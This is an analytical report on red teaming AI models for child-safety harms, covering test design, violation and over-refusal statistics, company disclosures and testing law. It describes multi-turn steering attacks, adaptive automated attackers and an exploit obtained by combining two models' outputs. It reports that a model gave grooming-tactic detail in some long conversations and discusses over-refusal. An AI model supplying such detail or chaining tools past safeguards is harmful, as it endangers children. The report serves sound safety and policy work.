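# Stress-testing AI models and building safeguards against misuse during development, with a focus on protecting children

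## Background: the harms, the people involved and the stages of development

Stress-testing, or red teaming, is a structured attempt to make an AI model fail so that its developer can fix the weaknesses found. Companies test generative AI, which produces text, images, video or sound on request, for many harms, from disinformation to terrorism. Testing is most difficult for the sexual abuse of children. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. US law forbids generating it even as a test, so developers must find out whether a model can produce CSAM without generating any.

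Offenders do not observe this limit. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, wrote in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) that if developers don't test their models for these abilities, "bad actors will do so regardless". Deliberately using a model for harm while trying to get around its safeguards is usually called adversarial misuse. A safeguard is any measure in the data, the model or the service that makes misuse harder.

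Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, that ordinary safety methods fit this problem badly. Most of those methods assume that researchers can look at the harmful data, share a standard set of test cases and prompt a model to see what it produces. Here the law obstructs each of these steps. The tolerance for failure is also lower than elsewhere, since a single output can be a crime and can hurt a particular child. The work can also harm the people who do it, and Kale and colleagues name trauma and PTSD among the risks of exposure.

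### How AI puts children at risk

Children can appear in AI imagery, be targeted by adults who use AI, or use chatbots themselves. A developer that tests for harms in one of these situations learns little about the others.

Most published statistics concern sexual depictions of children. AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is made wholly or partly with generative AI, so the term covers altered photographs as well as images of children who never existed. Thorn describes offenders who produce new images of children who have already survived abuse, and others who sexualise ordinary photographs. Some of the people making these images are children who use them to bully classmates. Kale and colleagues cite a finding that 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 report being victims of deepfake nudes.

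Abuse images of wholly fictional children still take up police time, because investigators search abuse imagery for children in danger and every convincing fake adds to what they have to search. Thorn also argues that the material feeds demand and makes abuse seem normal. The research it cites for this shows a link between viewing and contact offending, but not that viewing causes it.

British children can report nude or sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a helpline run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK hotline for child sexual abuse imagery, and the counselling service Childline. Since 2025 they have been able to mark an image as faked. In *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), the IWF counted 397 reports with suspected fakes in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the imagery met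 the legal threshold in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 ones. The label is based on the child's own belief and covers any kind of editing, not just AI. Some of the rise may come from more children using the option, which is still new.

Adults also use AI to reach children directly. Grooming means building a trusting relationship with a child in order to abuse them. Sexual extortion means threatening to spread intimate images unless the child pays, sends more images or meets some other demand. Generative AI can help an offender write the messages, and it can create a compromising picture where none existed. Here, "exploitation text" means writing that sexualises children, grooms or extorts them, or seeks or advertises CSAM. Thorn's broader term, child sexual exploitation material, also covers images and audio.

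Most of what is known about how often AI is used in sexual extortion comes from victims. Kale and colleagues cite a study in which 13% of US victims said that the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material, and an Australian survey of young people in which 41% of victims said that the material had been digitally manipulated. Digital manipulation is a broader category than AI use, so these figures can't be used to compare the two countries. The children targeted for extortion also differ from those shown in AI-generated abuse images. According to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026), boys were involved in 95% of sexual extortion reports to Report Remove, which include cases with and without AI. According to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated abuse images that the IWF assessed in 2025. Test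 cases based only on the images would therefore miss most of the boys targeted for extortion.

Chatbots can harm children without an offender being present. *Safety by Design* (2025), Thorn's review of the industry's first year of commitments, lists chatbots with adult personas that sexually engage child users among the tools that are too easy to find online, but doesn't estimate how many there are. A child in such a conversation isn't trying to get around safeguards, so this isn't adversarial misuse, and a safeguard designed to stop a determined offender may not protect the child.

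### How developers build a generative model

Developers start work on a model by collecting very large amounts of text, images or video, often by copying public web pages with little cleaning. The data can include CSAM, which researchers have found in datasets used to train popular models. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint (its hash) with a list of fingerprints of known abuse material, so it can catch only material that someone has already catalogued. To catch new material, developers need a classifier, a model that scores content for how likely it is to belong to a prohibited category. Classifiers can miss prohibited content or flag content that is allowed.

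In the main training run, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, a huge set of numbers also called weights, until the model reproduces the patterns in the data. The finished model can often combine concepts that appeared only separately in that data, which researchers call concept combination, concept fusion or compositional generalisation. Kale and colleagues show this with a harmless example. They trained image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses, and the models could generate blonde people in glasses. Removing CSAM from the training data may therefore not be enough to stop a model from generating it, because a model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine them.

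The next stage is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Too much training to refuse leads to over-refusal, where the model also refuses legitimate requests, such as a survivor asking for help. Offenders also fine-tune models whose parameters they can obtain, to undo the developer's training.

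Testing belongs alongside all of these steps. In a test round, a developer chooses threats, tests the model, grades the results, repairs the model and tests again. The usual score is the violation rate, the share of test attempts that yield a prohibited output. A falling rate can mislead, because the model may have learned only the cases used to repair it. Careful developers therefore keep a held-out test, a set of cases that never enters training. Where the law prohibits testing an ability directly, developers can estimate it with a proxy test, a legal test of a related ability.

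The developer then releases the model. Some companies keep the parameters private and offer the model only through their own service, where they can filter requests and close accounts. Others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These models often spread through hosting platforms, which store other people's models and let users download or run them. At release, a developer can also attach a provenance signal to the model's output, meaning metadata or a hidden watermark that shows a file came from AI and from which system. Developers later update their models, and a new version may have abilities that the old one lacked, so earlier test results are of limited use.

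### Who does the work

Developers and hosting platforms make most of the decisions described so far. Some companies, such as Google, build models and also host models that other firms built.

Hotlines receive and check reports of abuse material and work to get the material removed. The main American hotline is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Its British counterpart, the IWF, is a non-profit that works with technology companies around the world. In 2025 the IWF assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed 311,610 of them, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and it added hashes of 317,101 images and videos to the list that companies use for matching.

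The law divides powers awkwardly among these groups. In the US, as Kale and colleagues describe it, developers can get hashes from the hotlines but generally can't see or train on the material behind them. Hotlines can hold the material and give others secure access to it for building detection tools, but they aren't allowed to test whether a generative model can produce more. Police are allowed to do all of this, but they may lack the budget or technical skill to test the models.

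In the UK, much of the technical work falls to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* presents the safety protocol that AISI and Thorn have published for developers and hosting platforms. AISI also helped shape legislation that would let the government authorise a small number of organisations to test models directly. AISI says most companies have so far had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". It doesn't expect direct testing to solve the problem alone, because offenders will keep trying to misuse models after release, especially open-weight models that they run on their own machines.

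Thorn drafts the guidance, collects the companies' progress reports, supplies detection software and consulting to industry, and publishes research on the problem. These roles give it an unusually good view of the field, but they also mean that few sources on industry practice are independent of it.

### The 2024 principles

The phrase "iterative stress-testing" entered this field through principles that the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human published with AI companies in April 2024. According to All Tech Is Human, Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn led the working group. The group applied to AI the older idea of "safety by design", which holds that a company should look for threats while it designs a product instead of adding protections after someone gets hurt.

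The principles cover three stages. At the *develop* stage, companies should keep abuse material out of the training data, stress-test the model and build in provenance signals. At the *deploy* stage, they should release a model only after evaluating it for child safety, and protect the service and the hosting around it. The *maintain* stage covers later work, such as removing models and services that offenders built for abuse, and keeping up with new methods.

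Stress-testing is part of the first stage. The principles call on companies to conduct "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" for these abilities, "within the bounds of law", and to feed the findings back into training. Thorn's guidance accompanying the principles calls for this throughout development, and again whenever an update measurably increases a model's abilities in the risk areas. It distinguishes red teaming from what it calls a safety assessment, which checks a model against criteria fixed in advance.

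Thorn recommends that after each round, the new version of a model should be less able to produce prohibited content from the same query. This standard is weaker than it looks, because a developer could meet it by fixing the model's response to that query but not to similar ones. Testing on held-out queries would catch this.

Ten companies signed the principles in April 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Mistral AI, Stability AI, Metaphysic and Civitai. Thorn (2024) reported that Invoke, an AI image generation platform, joined in July and that the outsourcing firm Teleperformance promised to support its clients in meeting the principles. The list includes builders of general-purpose models as well as Civitai, a platform for models made by other people. Hugging Face, a major hosting platform, and the developer Inflection appear on the cover of the guidance but are not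 among the signatories.

Signing also committed the companies to publish their progress. The first report to cover all eleven, by Portnoff and Simpson (2025) in *Safety by Design*, covers progress up to April 2025. Five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI) pointed to their own transparency documents, and others answered a survey. The report states that Thorn did not audit any of this information, so the commitments are decent evidence only of what companies say they do.

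### How much material there is

IWF analysts have monitored AI imagery since early 2023, and campaigners and ministers quote their counts more than any others. Whether the counts show a rise depends on what is counted. In November 2025 the UK government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that reports had more than doubled, from 199 in January to October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. A "report" here is a web page, which may hold one image or many. According to the announcement's notes, the number of individual images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560.

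The IWF has since published full-year figures in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and a half-year count for 2026:

| Period | Reports | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The number of stills for 2024 is the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 items minus the other figures. The full-year count of reports for 2024 covers only realistic imagery, which may explain why it is lower than the government's count for ten months.

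The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025 (bdnews24, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). Most showed girls, and most showed children aged 7 to 13, though the IWF (2026) also found images of children under two. The half-year total is slightly below the total for all of 2024. In 2025, the number of still images fell while the number of videos rose sharply. The IWF suggests that some makers moved from stills to video as open-source video models became widely available that year. The 2026 figure covers only still images, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), so it doesn't show whether makers have gone back to stills or are producing more of both.

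The IWF points out that the totals also depend on where analysts look. AISI cites an IWF investigation that found 3,512 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. That is more than half of the count for the first half of 2026, so a single search can change a year's total substantially.

AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. Of these, 23% were in the gravest category under UK law, compared with 15% of the other images. The true share of AI-generated images is probably higher than 1%. Analysts used to recognise them partly by their overly polished look, but the IWF says this stopped working in 2025 because many of the new images are grainy, badly lit and ordinary.

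## How a round of stress-testing works

In a test round, the developer writes rules, collects test cases, runs them, and then decides whether to go on with the model or hold it back. Its choices in the first three steps can change the final score a lot without making the model any safer, so a published score means little without an account of how the developer got it.

### Choosing threats and writing the rules

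Testers begin with a threat model, a written account of who might misuse the system, what they would want from it and how much access they would have. What they would want depends on the product. Google told Thorn, for the 2025 progress report, that it matches its prompts to what each model can do, for example by testing text models with prompts about grooming and image models with prompts about sexualised images. Thorn's 2024 guidance also warns that a text model can give an offender practical advice on abusing a child or hiding the abuse, a threat that a developer worried mainly about imagery could overlook.

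Test results also depend on how testers access the model. On a company's own chat website, the model runs with that company's filters and its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. A business that connects its own app to the model through an application programming interface (API) can write its own system prompt or use none. An open-weight model run at home has only the safeguards trained into it, and the user may be able to remove those. A test run only on the website therefore shows a developer little about how the same model behaves inside someone else's app.

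Testers also need written rules that separate violations from acceptable answers. Some of these lines are hard to draw because an image can be CSAM under Thorn's definition without showing any sexual activity, and who counts as a minor depends on the jurisdiction. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on the technical questions that new laws on sexual imagery raise, attributes the scarcity of research in the area to differences like these, legal barriers to testing safeguards, and the toll on researchers.

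The rules also have to protect legitimate requests. A survivor looking for help, a parent asking about the signs of grooming and a moderator learning to spot it all use words that an offender might use. The right answer can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it knows or believes to be under 18, so a reply that passes for an adult can fail for a teenager.

### Collecting test cases

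Developers ask experts to write test cases, generate them with software, and copy them from past abuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines the first two methods, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is a document describing the tests a developer ran on a new model.) For long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user.

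Automation increases the number of test cases faster than the number of ideas behind them. Anthropic's new test for influence operations, a different harm, generates ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios. If none of the scenarios covers a type of misuse, it will be missing from all 160 conversations.

Cases from real use keep the test close to what people do. Google draws on intelligence reports, and OpenAI builds what it calls Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations with its deployed models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company introduced them because models scored so well on its earlier tests that the scores no longer showed progress. Observed cases include only abuse that somebody has noticed, and they may miss things that a new model makes possible for the first time.

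When a test uses cases that earlier models got wrong, part of the gap between an old model and its successor also comes from how the developer chose the prompts. Suppose two models each fail on 3% of a large pool of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 97%, although neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in a test that uses attacks other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, saying it expected those earlier models to score lower.

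A complete test set includes legitimate requests, to measure over-refusal, and covers more than one language. Anthropic's harmless requests span the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful ones. Thorn advises companies not to offer a service in any language in which they can't protect users. Few companies could test enough languages to meet that standard, since general-purpose models answer in far more than seven.

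### Running the tests and grading the answers

Anthropic and OpenAI both run their main safety tests on the model without the filters and monitoring that surround it in service. This makes sense because it shows what happens if those protections fail, but the scores don't reflect what users of the finished product would encounter. Anthropic reports results both through the API with no system prompt and with a near-final version of the system prompt for its consumer service, claude.ai.

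If the prohibited output would itself be illegal, testers have to stop short of producing it and use proxy tests instead. Because a test can still produce illegal material by accident, Thorn asks companies to write down in advance how staff should lawfully report and preserve it, and to train testers in the procedure. It also asks companies to support testers' mental health and to check that outside contractors do the same for their own staff.

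Google says its tests in 2024 led to the evaluation of more than 700,000 responses. Grading them at thirty seconds each would take one person about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. Developers with this many responses need software to do much of the grading, and the software makes mistakes.

A grading model's mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 10 answers out of 10,000 break the rules. A grading model that catches nine of them and wrongly flags half a percent of the rest will flag about 59 answers, 50 of which are harmless. The developer would report a violation rate of 0.59% when the true rate is 0.1%. People can correct the overcount by checking every flagged answer. Violations the grader missed are harder to find, because someone has to read a sample of the thousands of answers it passed.

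The score also depends on how strict the rules are. Anthropic says it grades single requests conservatively to see more kinds of failure. On drug questions, for instance, it counted many answers as failures because they included procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use. Companies also revise their rules, graders and prompts between models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI warn that scores in older cards may not match those in newer ones. Comparing models within a single card is therefore a better way to identify a trend.

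Grading produces a violation rate and, from the legitimate requests, an over-refusal rate. Companies often publish the violation rate in reverse, as a "harmless" or "safe completion" rate, so 99.9% harmless means a violation rate of 0.1%. Developers need both the violation rate and the over-refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero but would be useless.

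### Repairing the model and testing it again

A developer can fix a failure by fine-tuning the model or by changing something outside it, such as the system prompt or a filter. Mistral AI, a French developer, told Thorn that its choice depends on the problem. Anthropic said it passes test results to its fine-tuning and safeguards teams, and that some results have led it to update its classifiers, usage policy and plans for testing later models.

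Fixes made outside the model are faster, but they protect fewer people. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported "room for improvement in some areas of child safety". It said changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with this, and it was working on a fix in training for future models. Businesses that use the model through the API don't get the claude.ai system prompt, so they don't benefit from those changes.

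An invented example shows why the retest needs new prompts. A developer makes 2,000 attempts, each with a different prompt, and finds 60 violations, a rate of 3%. It fine-tunes the model on those 60 failures, runs the same 2,000 prompts again, and finds no violations. By the standard in Thorn's guidance, which is whether the new version does better on the same query, the repair has worked completely.

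The developer then runs a held-out test of 2,000 prompts and finds 30 violations, or 1.5%. If both sets came from the same source, the repair has cut the rate by about half. The margin of error is about half a percentage point either way on 30 out of 2,000 and about three quarters of a point on 60 out of 2,000, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the true rate is still well above zero, which the developer would not know without the second set. Some of what the model learned applies to new prompts, and some applies only to the prompts in the first set.

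A careful developer would also run the held-out prompts on the old model. Otherwise it can't tell whether the 1.5% reflects a better model or an easier set of prompts. It would rerun the legitimate requests too, since the simplest way for a model to stop failing is to refuse more. It can use a held-out set this way only once, because after the team reads the 30 new failures and trains on them, the next round needs fresh prompts.

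Even the perfect score on the old prompts doesn't prove that the repair fully worked, because a generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Since the repair, the developer has tried each of the 60 previously failed prompts only once, and a model that still fails on 5% of tries could pass all 60.

### What zero failures can prove

That last figure comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. Let p be the true violation rate, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen attempt yields a prohibited output. Each attempt is safe with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n independent attempts are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p to find the highest rate reasonably consistent with zero failures. When p is small, the answer is very close to 3/n.

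With 3,000 random trials and no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, 100,000 such attempts on a service would produce about 100 prohibited outputs. Child safety requires very low failure rates, and lowering the limit to about 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

A low success rate for attacks gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a person who makes 700 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. After 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. Account bans and usage limits matter partly because they reduce the number of attempts.

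The more serious problem is that the rule of three assumes random trials, and offenders don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose a model always fails on one unusual kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 of the prompts the tester draws from. A test with 3,000 random prompts will miss it about 97% of the time. The tester will correctly conclude that the average violation rate is below 0.1%, but an offender who finds that kind of request will succeed every time and can tell others.

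Adding more random prompts helps only slowly here. Developers need testers who search as offenders do, by noticing what nearly worked and trying again. OpenAI does this with automated attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training, so the test also shows whether the model can resist unfamiliar methods. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models, but this result depends on the attackers OpenAI has, and a patient group of people may find something they miss.

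### Deciding whether to go on, and when to test again

At the end of a round, someone has to decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable. The developer can release the model, release it to a few users first, add a safeguard or go back to training. Mistral AI told Thorn that if a known weakness surfaces before release, its governance rules ensure that mitigations are in place before the model goes out. It is largely unclear from this how serious a weakness has to be to require mitigation.

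A limit fixed before testing is harder to relax than a judgment made close to the launch date. Yet the companies' published accounts mostly compare a model with its predecessors. In its child-safety results for Fable 5.1, Anthropic notes that the scores for long conversations are within the margin of error of other recent models, but it names no score that would have stopped the release. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise described performance across several areas, including child safety, as comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Such comparisons detect a sudden drop but are bad at detecting a slow decline, because each model can be slightly worse than the one before and still fall within the margin.

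Thorn's guidance calls for rounds throughout development and after risky updates, but doesn't specify whether a developer should test after every minor feature or only after major ones. OpenAI's figures support testing often. On OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.836 out of 1 in the category "Sexual". The May update of the same model scored 0.989 and the June update 0.970, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 in August. The category is too broad for these to be child-safety scores, but they show how much a model's behaviour can change within a few months, and that a later model can score lower than an earlier one.

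Testing continues after release. Google told Thorn that it watches for new trends in misuse, for instance through intelligence vendors, and tests its released models for the risks that emerge. OpenAI reruns attacks that worked in earlier testing periods to check that old weaknesses haven't come back.

### What companies told Thorn about their testing

The 2025 progress report is the best single source on what the signatories say they do under the stress-testing principle, but Thorn did not audit any of it. The companies chose which numbers to report, and these mostly measure effort.

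Google gave the largest figures. It told Thorn that it had developed more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for child safety, covering text, image, video and audio, and that its 2024 exercises led to the evaluation of over 700,000 responses. If all the responses came from those prompts, each prompt produced about 37 on average. Repetition is useful because a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth, but it would also mean that the 700,000 responses represent far fewer distinct ideas about how an offender might behave. Google did not say how many responses broke its rules, so the figures can't show whether its models are safe or getting safer.

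Anthropic reported that it had stress-tested 100% of its models for the ability to produce CSAM and exploitation material. Its own child-safety experts lead the testing, and it also commissions tests from outside specialists. The percentage doesn't measure how hard the tests were or what they found. Anthropic's models at the time could not produce images, video or audio. OpenAI said that it combines training, red teaming and separate safety models for all of its text, image, audio and video models, but it gave no figures for the tests.

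Meta was the most direct about the law, telling Thorn that the US ban on creating CSAM, which applies even to safety testing, limits what it can red team for. It tests for violations adjacent to CSAM instead and fixes what it finds, partly through fine-tuning. Meta believes its testing is "highly effective" at finding weaknesses, but this is hard for outsiders to assess because the law also prevents Meta from checking its tests against actual attempts to generate CSAM. Kale and colleagues describe the same obstacle but call the restrictions ethical and necessary.

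Some signatories had done much less. Metaphysic, which makes photorealistic video for film studios, had carried out two red-teaming exercises as dry runs. It said it had put curating its training data first and planned to start regular red teaming in early 2025. Thorn's report, which covers the period up to April 2025, still lists regular red teaming among the things Metaphysic had not yet done.

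In other cases Thorn found that companies had done what they promised, but the promise required little of them. Mistral AI's tests for exploitation material were automated, and the company described further red teaming as a priority for 2025. Civitai and Invoke said they had nothing to stress-test because they don't build their own models. Invoke did test its new system for monitoring users' prompts, running it alongside the old one before switching. It's unclear from Civitai's answer who tests the models it hosts.

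### Child-safety scores in the 2026 system cards

System cards come closer than the progress report to showing results. Anthropic's September 2026 card has a separate section on child safety with two kinds of test. In a single-turn test, the model answers one request, and graders check whether the answer helped with the harm. In a multi-turn test, a simulated user tries to steer the model gradually toward a harmful result over several exchanges. The model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

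| Model | Single-turn, harmless answers (API) | Multi-turn, appropriate conversations (API) | Multi-turn, appropriate conversations (claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% (±0.15) | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 86% (±4) | 99% (±2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% (±0.05) | 88% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 88% (±5) | 98% (±2) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% (±5) | – |

The single-turn test hardly distinguishes the models any more. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on about one request in a thousand, and three of the other models didn't fail at all. On the multi-turn test, Fable 5.1 failed in about one conversation in six. The two tests use different cases and grading, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of longer conversations. But it is very large, and a developer that ran only the single-turn test would have thought its safeguards were nearly complete.

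The last two columns differ mainly because of the system prompt. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in every test conversation. Anthropic therefore encourages developers who use the API to add their own safety instructions, but does not say how many do.

The training fix promised earlier is harder to judge. Fable 5.1's API score of 84% is the lowest of the five, although the margins of error overlap, so the table gives no evidence that training has improved the model's behaviour in long conversations about child safety. The fix may have worked for the particular problems Anthropic had in mind without raising the overall score.

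Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out failures. Anthropic doesn't give the number of child-safety conversations, but if the ±6 points around 84% are a standard 95% margin, there were about 140. By the rule of three, no failures in 140 conversations would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to around 2%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because conversations written from the same specification resemble each other and aren't fully independent trials.

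Anthropic's reviewers report that the model reliably refused clearly adversarial requests about child sexual abuse and often pointed users to places to report abuse or find support. In some longer conversations, however, it misjudged the purpose of the exchange and gave specific detail on subjects such as grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that this would not meaningfully help an offender because literature written to protect children contains the same detail. That may well be true of general information, but it is less convincing for a conversation, where a model can adapt what it knows to the situation the user describes. A score for the whole conversation doesn't separate general information from these adapted answers.

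The system prompt slightly increases over-refusal. Through the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the legitimate child-safety requests. On claude.ai, it refused 0.17% (about one in 600), compared with 1.35% (about one in 74) for Sonnet 5. Although both rates are small, the improvement matters because a refusal could harm someone disclosing abuse for the first time.

OpenAI's card covers less of this ground. Its set of fixed attacks on GPT-6 Astra deals with biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the high refusal rates on that set don't directly measure how the model responds to requests involving the sexual exploitation of children. The card does have tests for users under 18, including some on sexual content, and Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. Those tests measure how the model treats teenagers, not whether an adult could use it against them.

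Anthropic's tests don't cover generated images or video because Claude produces only text. The published scores also exclude the classifiers and monitoring used in the deployed product, so they understate its safety. The child-safety section mentions no outside testers, though Anthropic names several for cybersecurity. One of those firms spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and another ran over 6,700 prompts. Anthropic told Thorn that it commissions outside specialists on child safety, so they may have contributed without appearing in the card, but readers can't see what they tried.

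### Offending spread over many turns and tools

Thorn's guidance describes AI misuse at several stages of abuse, from producing the content used to target a child to getting advice on destroying evidence. An offender could spread these requests over a long conversation or over several companies' products. A test that sends one prompt to one model may miss this misuse, because some of the requests look harmless on their own.

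The scores in the Anthropic card suggest that longer conversations are riskier. They also show that at least one large developer no longer relies on single prompts. OpenAI has made a similar change for self-harm and violence. It tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about these harms in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and it has a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. A safeguard like that would suit grooming, where one friendly message to a child can look innocent, but the tests OpenAI describes are for self-harm and violence.

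Misuse spread over several tools is harder to test for. As a first step, Anthropic has tested whether Claude will help with the technical work behind abuse, such as building or automating systems that generate or distribute sexual material of children or non-consenting adults. A small number of responses gave some technical help under limited conditions, and additional safeguards reduced how often this happened. The test is useful because it treats the model as one component in a larger operation, but it examines only what Claude contributes.

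In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, outside testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining its output with the work of a second, less capable model. Anthropic points out that the weaker model supplied the critical steps and that its policy allows the answers Fable 5.1 gave. Both points are fair, but they also mean that a grader who read only Fable 5.1's answers could have passed them all. Cybersecurity testers can discover this because they can safely attempt the whole task in an isolated environment and see whether it works. Testers can't do the same with the abuse of a child, and none of the companies that described their stress-testing to Thorn mentions a test that follows one offence across several companies' products.

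## What testers may legally do and what developers are asked to do

A company can lawfully hire people to break into its own computer systems because it consents to the attempt. In the United States, however, no company can authorize its staff to try to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to test a model. The UK has passed a law that would let some testers do this, but it depends on further rules that ministers do not appear to have made yet.

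### Who may handle the material in the United States

Kale and colleagues summarise US law for four groups:

| | General public | AI developers and hosting platforms | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See or hold CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Get hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
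| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Companies have only narrow legal exceptions for handling CSAM. The law requires developers and hosting platforms to report and preserve CSAM. In certain cases, the law may also let them convert CSAM found on their own platforms into embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent images, and train a detection tool on those. To work with the images more directly, a company needs to partner with the police or a hotline.

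The ban in the last row of the table is the one that limits stress-testing. Hotline staff handle abuse images as part of their job, but even they may not ask a model to generate one. The ban therefore has little to do with how much of this material an organisation already sees or how far the state trusts it.

The table deals with imagery. Companies do test directly for exploitation text, and Anthropic's child-safety scores come from tests of that kind.

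### Why good intentions don't protect a tester

US law forbids intentionally generating CSAM, and a tester who prompts a model for it is acting intentionally, even if the goal is to fix the model. Prosecutors might well decline to charge a company that was testing its safeguards in good faith, but the company can't count on that, and the employees who typed the prompts could be charged too.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, is a prominent critic of this arrangement. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, she describes red teamers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs" against offenders who accept no such limits. She says companies that sincerely want to improve their models face legal risk if they try. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor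 that would let companies red team for CSAM without fear of prosecution.

Her proposal drew more attention in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualised images of people without their consent. According to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*, she called for immediate hearings on a safe harbor in a *New York Times* opinion article. Pixel Envy's blog post on the article, *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. That doubt is a fair reason not to expect too much from a safe harbor, which helps only companies that want to test.

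Kale and colleagues also want the law to allow testing, but they ask policymakers for a narrower "scoped, secure evaluation" by vetted institutions. Pfefferkorn's proposal would let developers test their own models, so they could test often and fix problems quickly. Limiting testing to vetted institutions would mean that fewer people handle illegal material, but a developer that needed a test after every significant update might have to wait.

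For now, some companies respond to the ban by testing related abilities that they may lawfully examine. Others avoid testing in this area entirely, according to a 2025 study by Grossman and colleagues that Kale and colleagues cite. They don't say how many companies do this, so it is unclear how common it is. Outsiders would struggle to identify these companies, because a company that never tested and one that tested and found nothing can both truthfully report no known failures.

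### American bills and state laws

Arkansas makes an exception for adversarial testing in its law against possessing CSAM, and Tech Policy Press describes it as one of several states to do so. The exception doesn't protect testers from federal law, which is stricter.

Two recent bills in Congress address related problems, but neither would protect someone who tests a model. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed the first in July 2025. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. Companies that followed the framework would get limited protection from civil lawsuits. Even if the bill covered testing, that protection would be of little use to a red teamer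 facing criminal prosecution. The site records no progress on the bill since the day Cornyn introduced it.

The Safe Cloud Storage Act has gone further. It passed the Senate in May 2026, and BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) shows no later step. The bill would shield cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM for police and prosecutors, if they have a contract with the agency and meet set security requirements. It doesn't address generative models, but it shows that senators will accept criminal immunity for a small group of companies under strict conditions. A safe harbor for testers could take much the same form, though allowing them to generate new material is a bigger step than allowing companies to store what the police already hold.

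### The UK's testing defence

UK law also covers images made without a camera. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a legal news article, explains that Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 in 1994 to cover "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A 2009 law covers certain non-photographic images. One lawyer quoted in the article sees a grey area for images that are highly realistic but still recognisably synthetic. The uncertainty is over which of the two offences applies, so it hardly matters for a tester.

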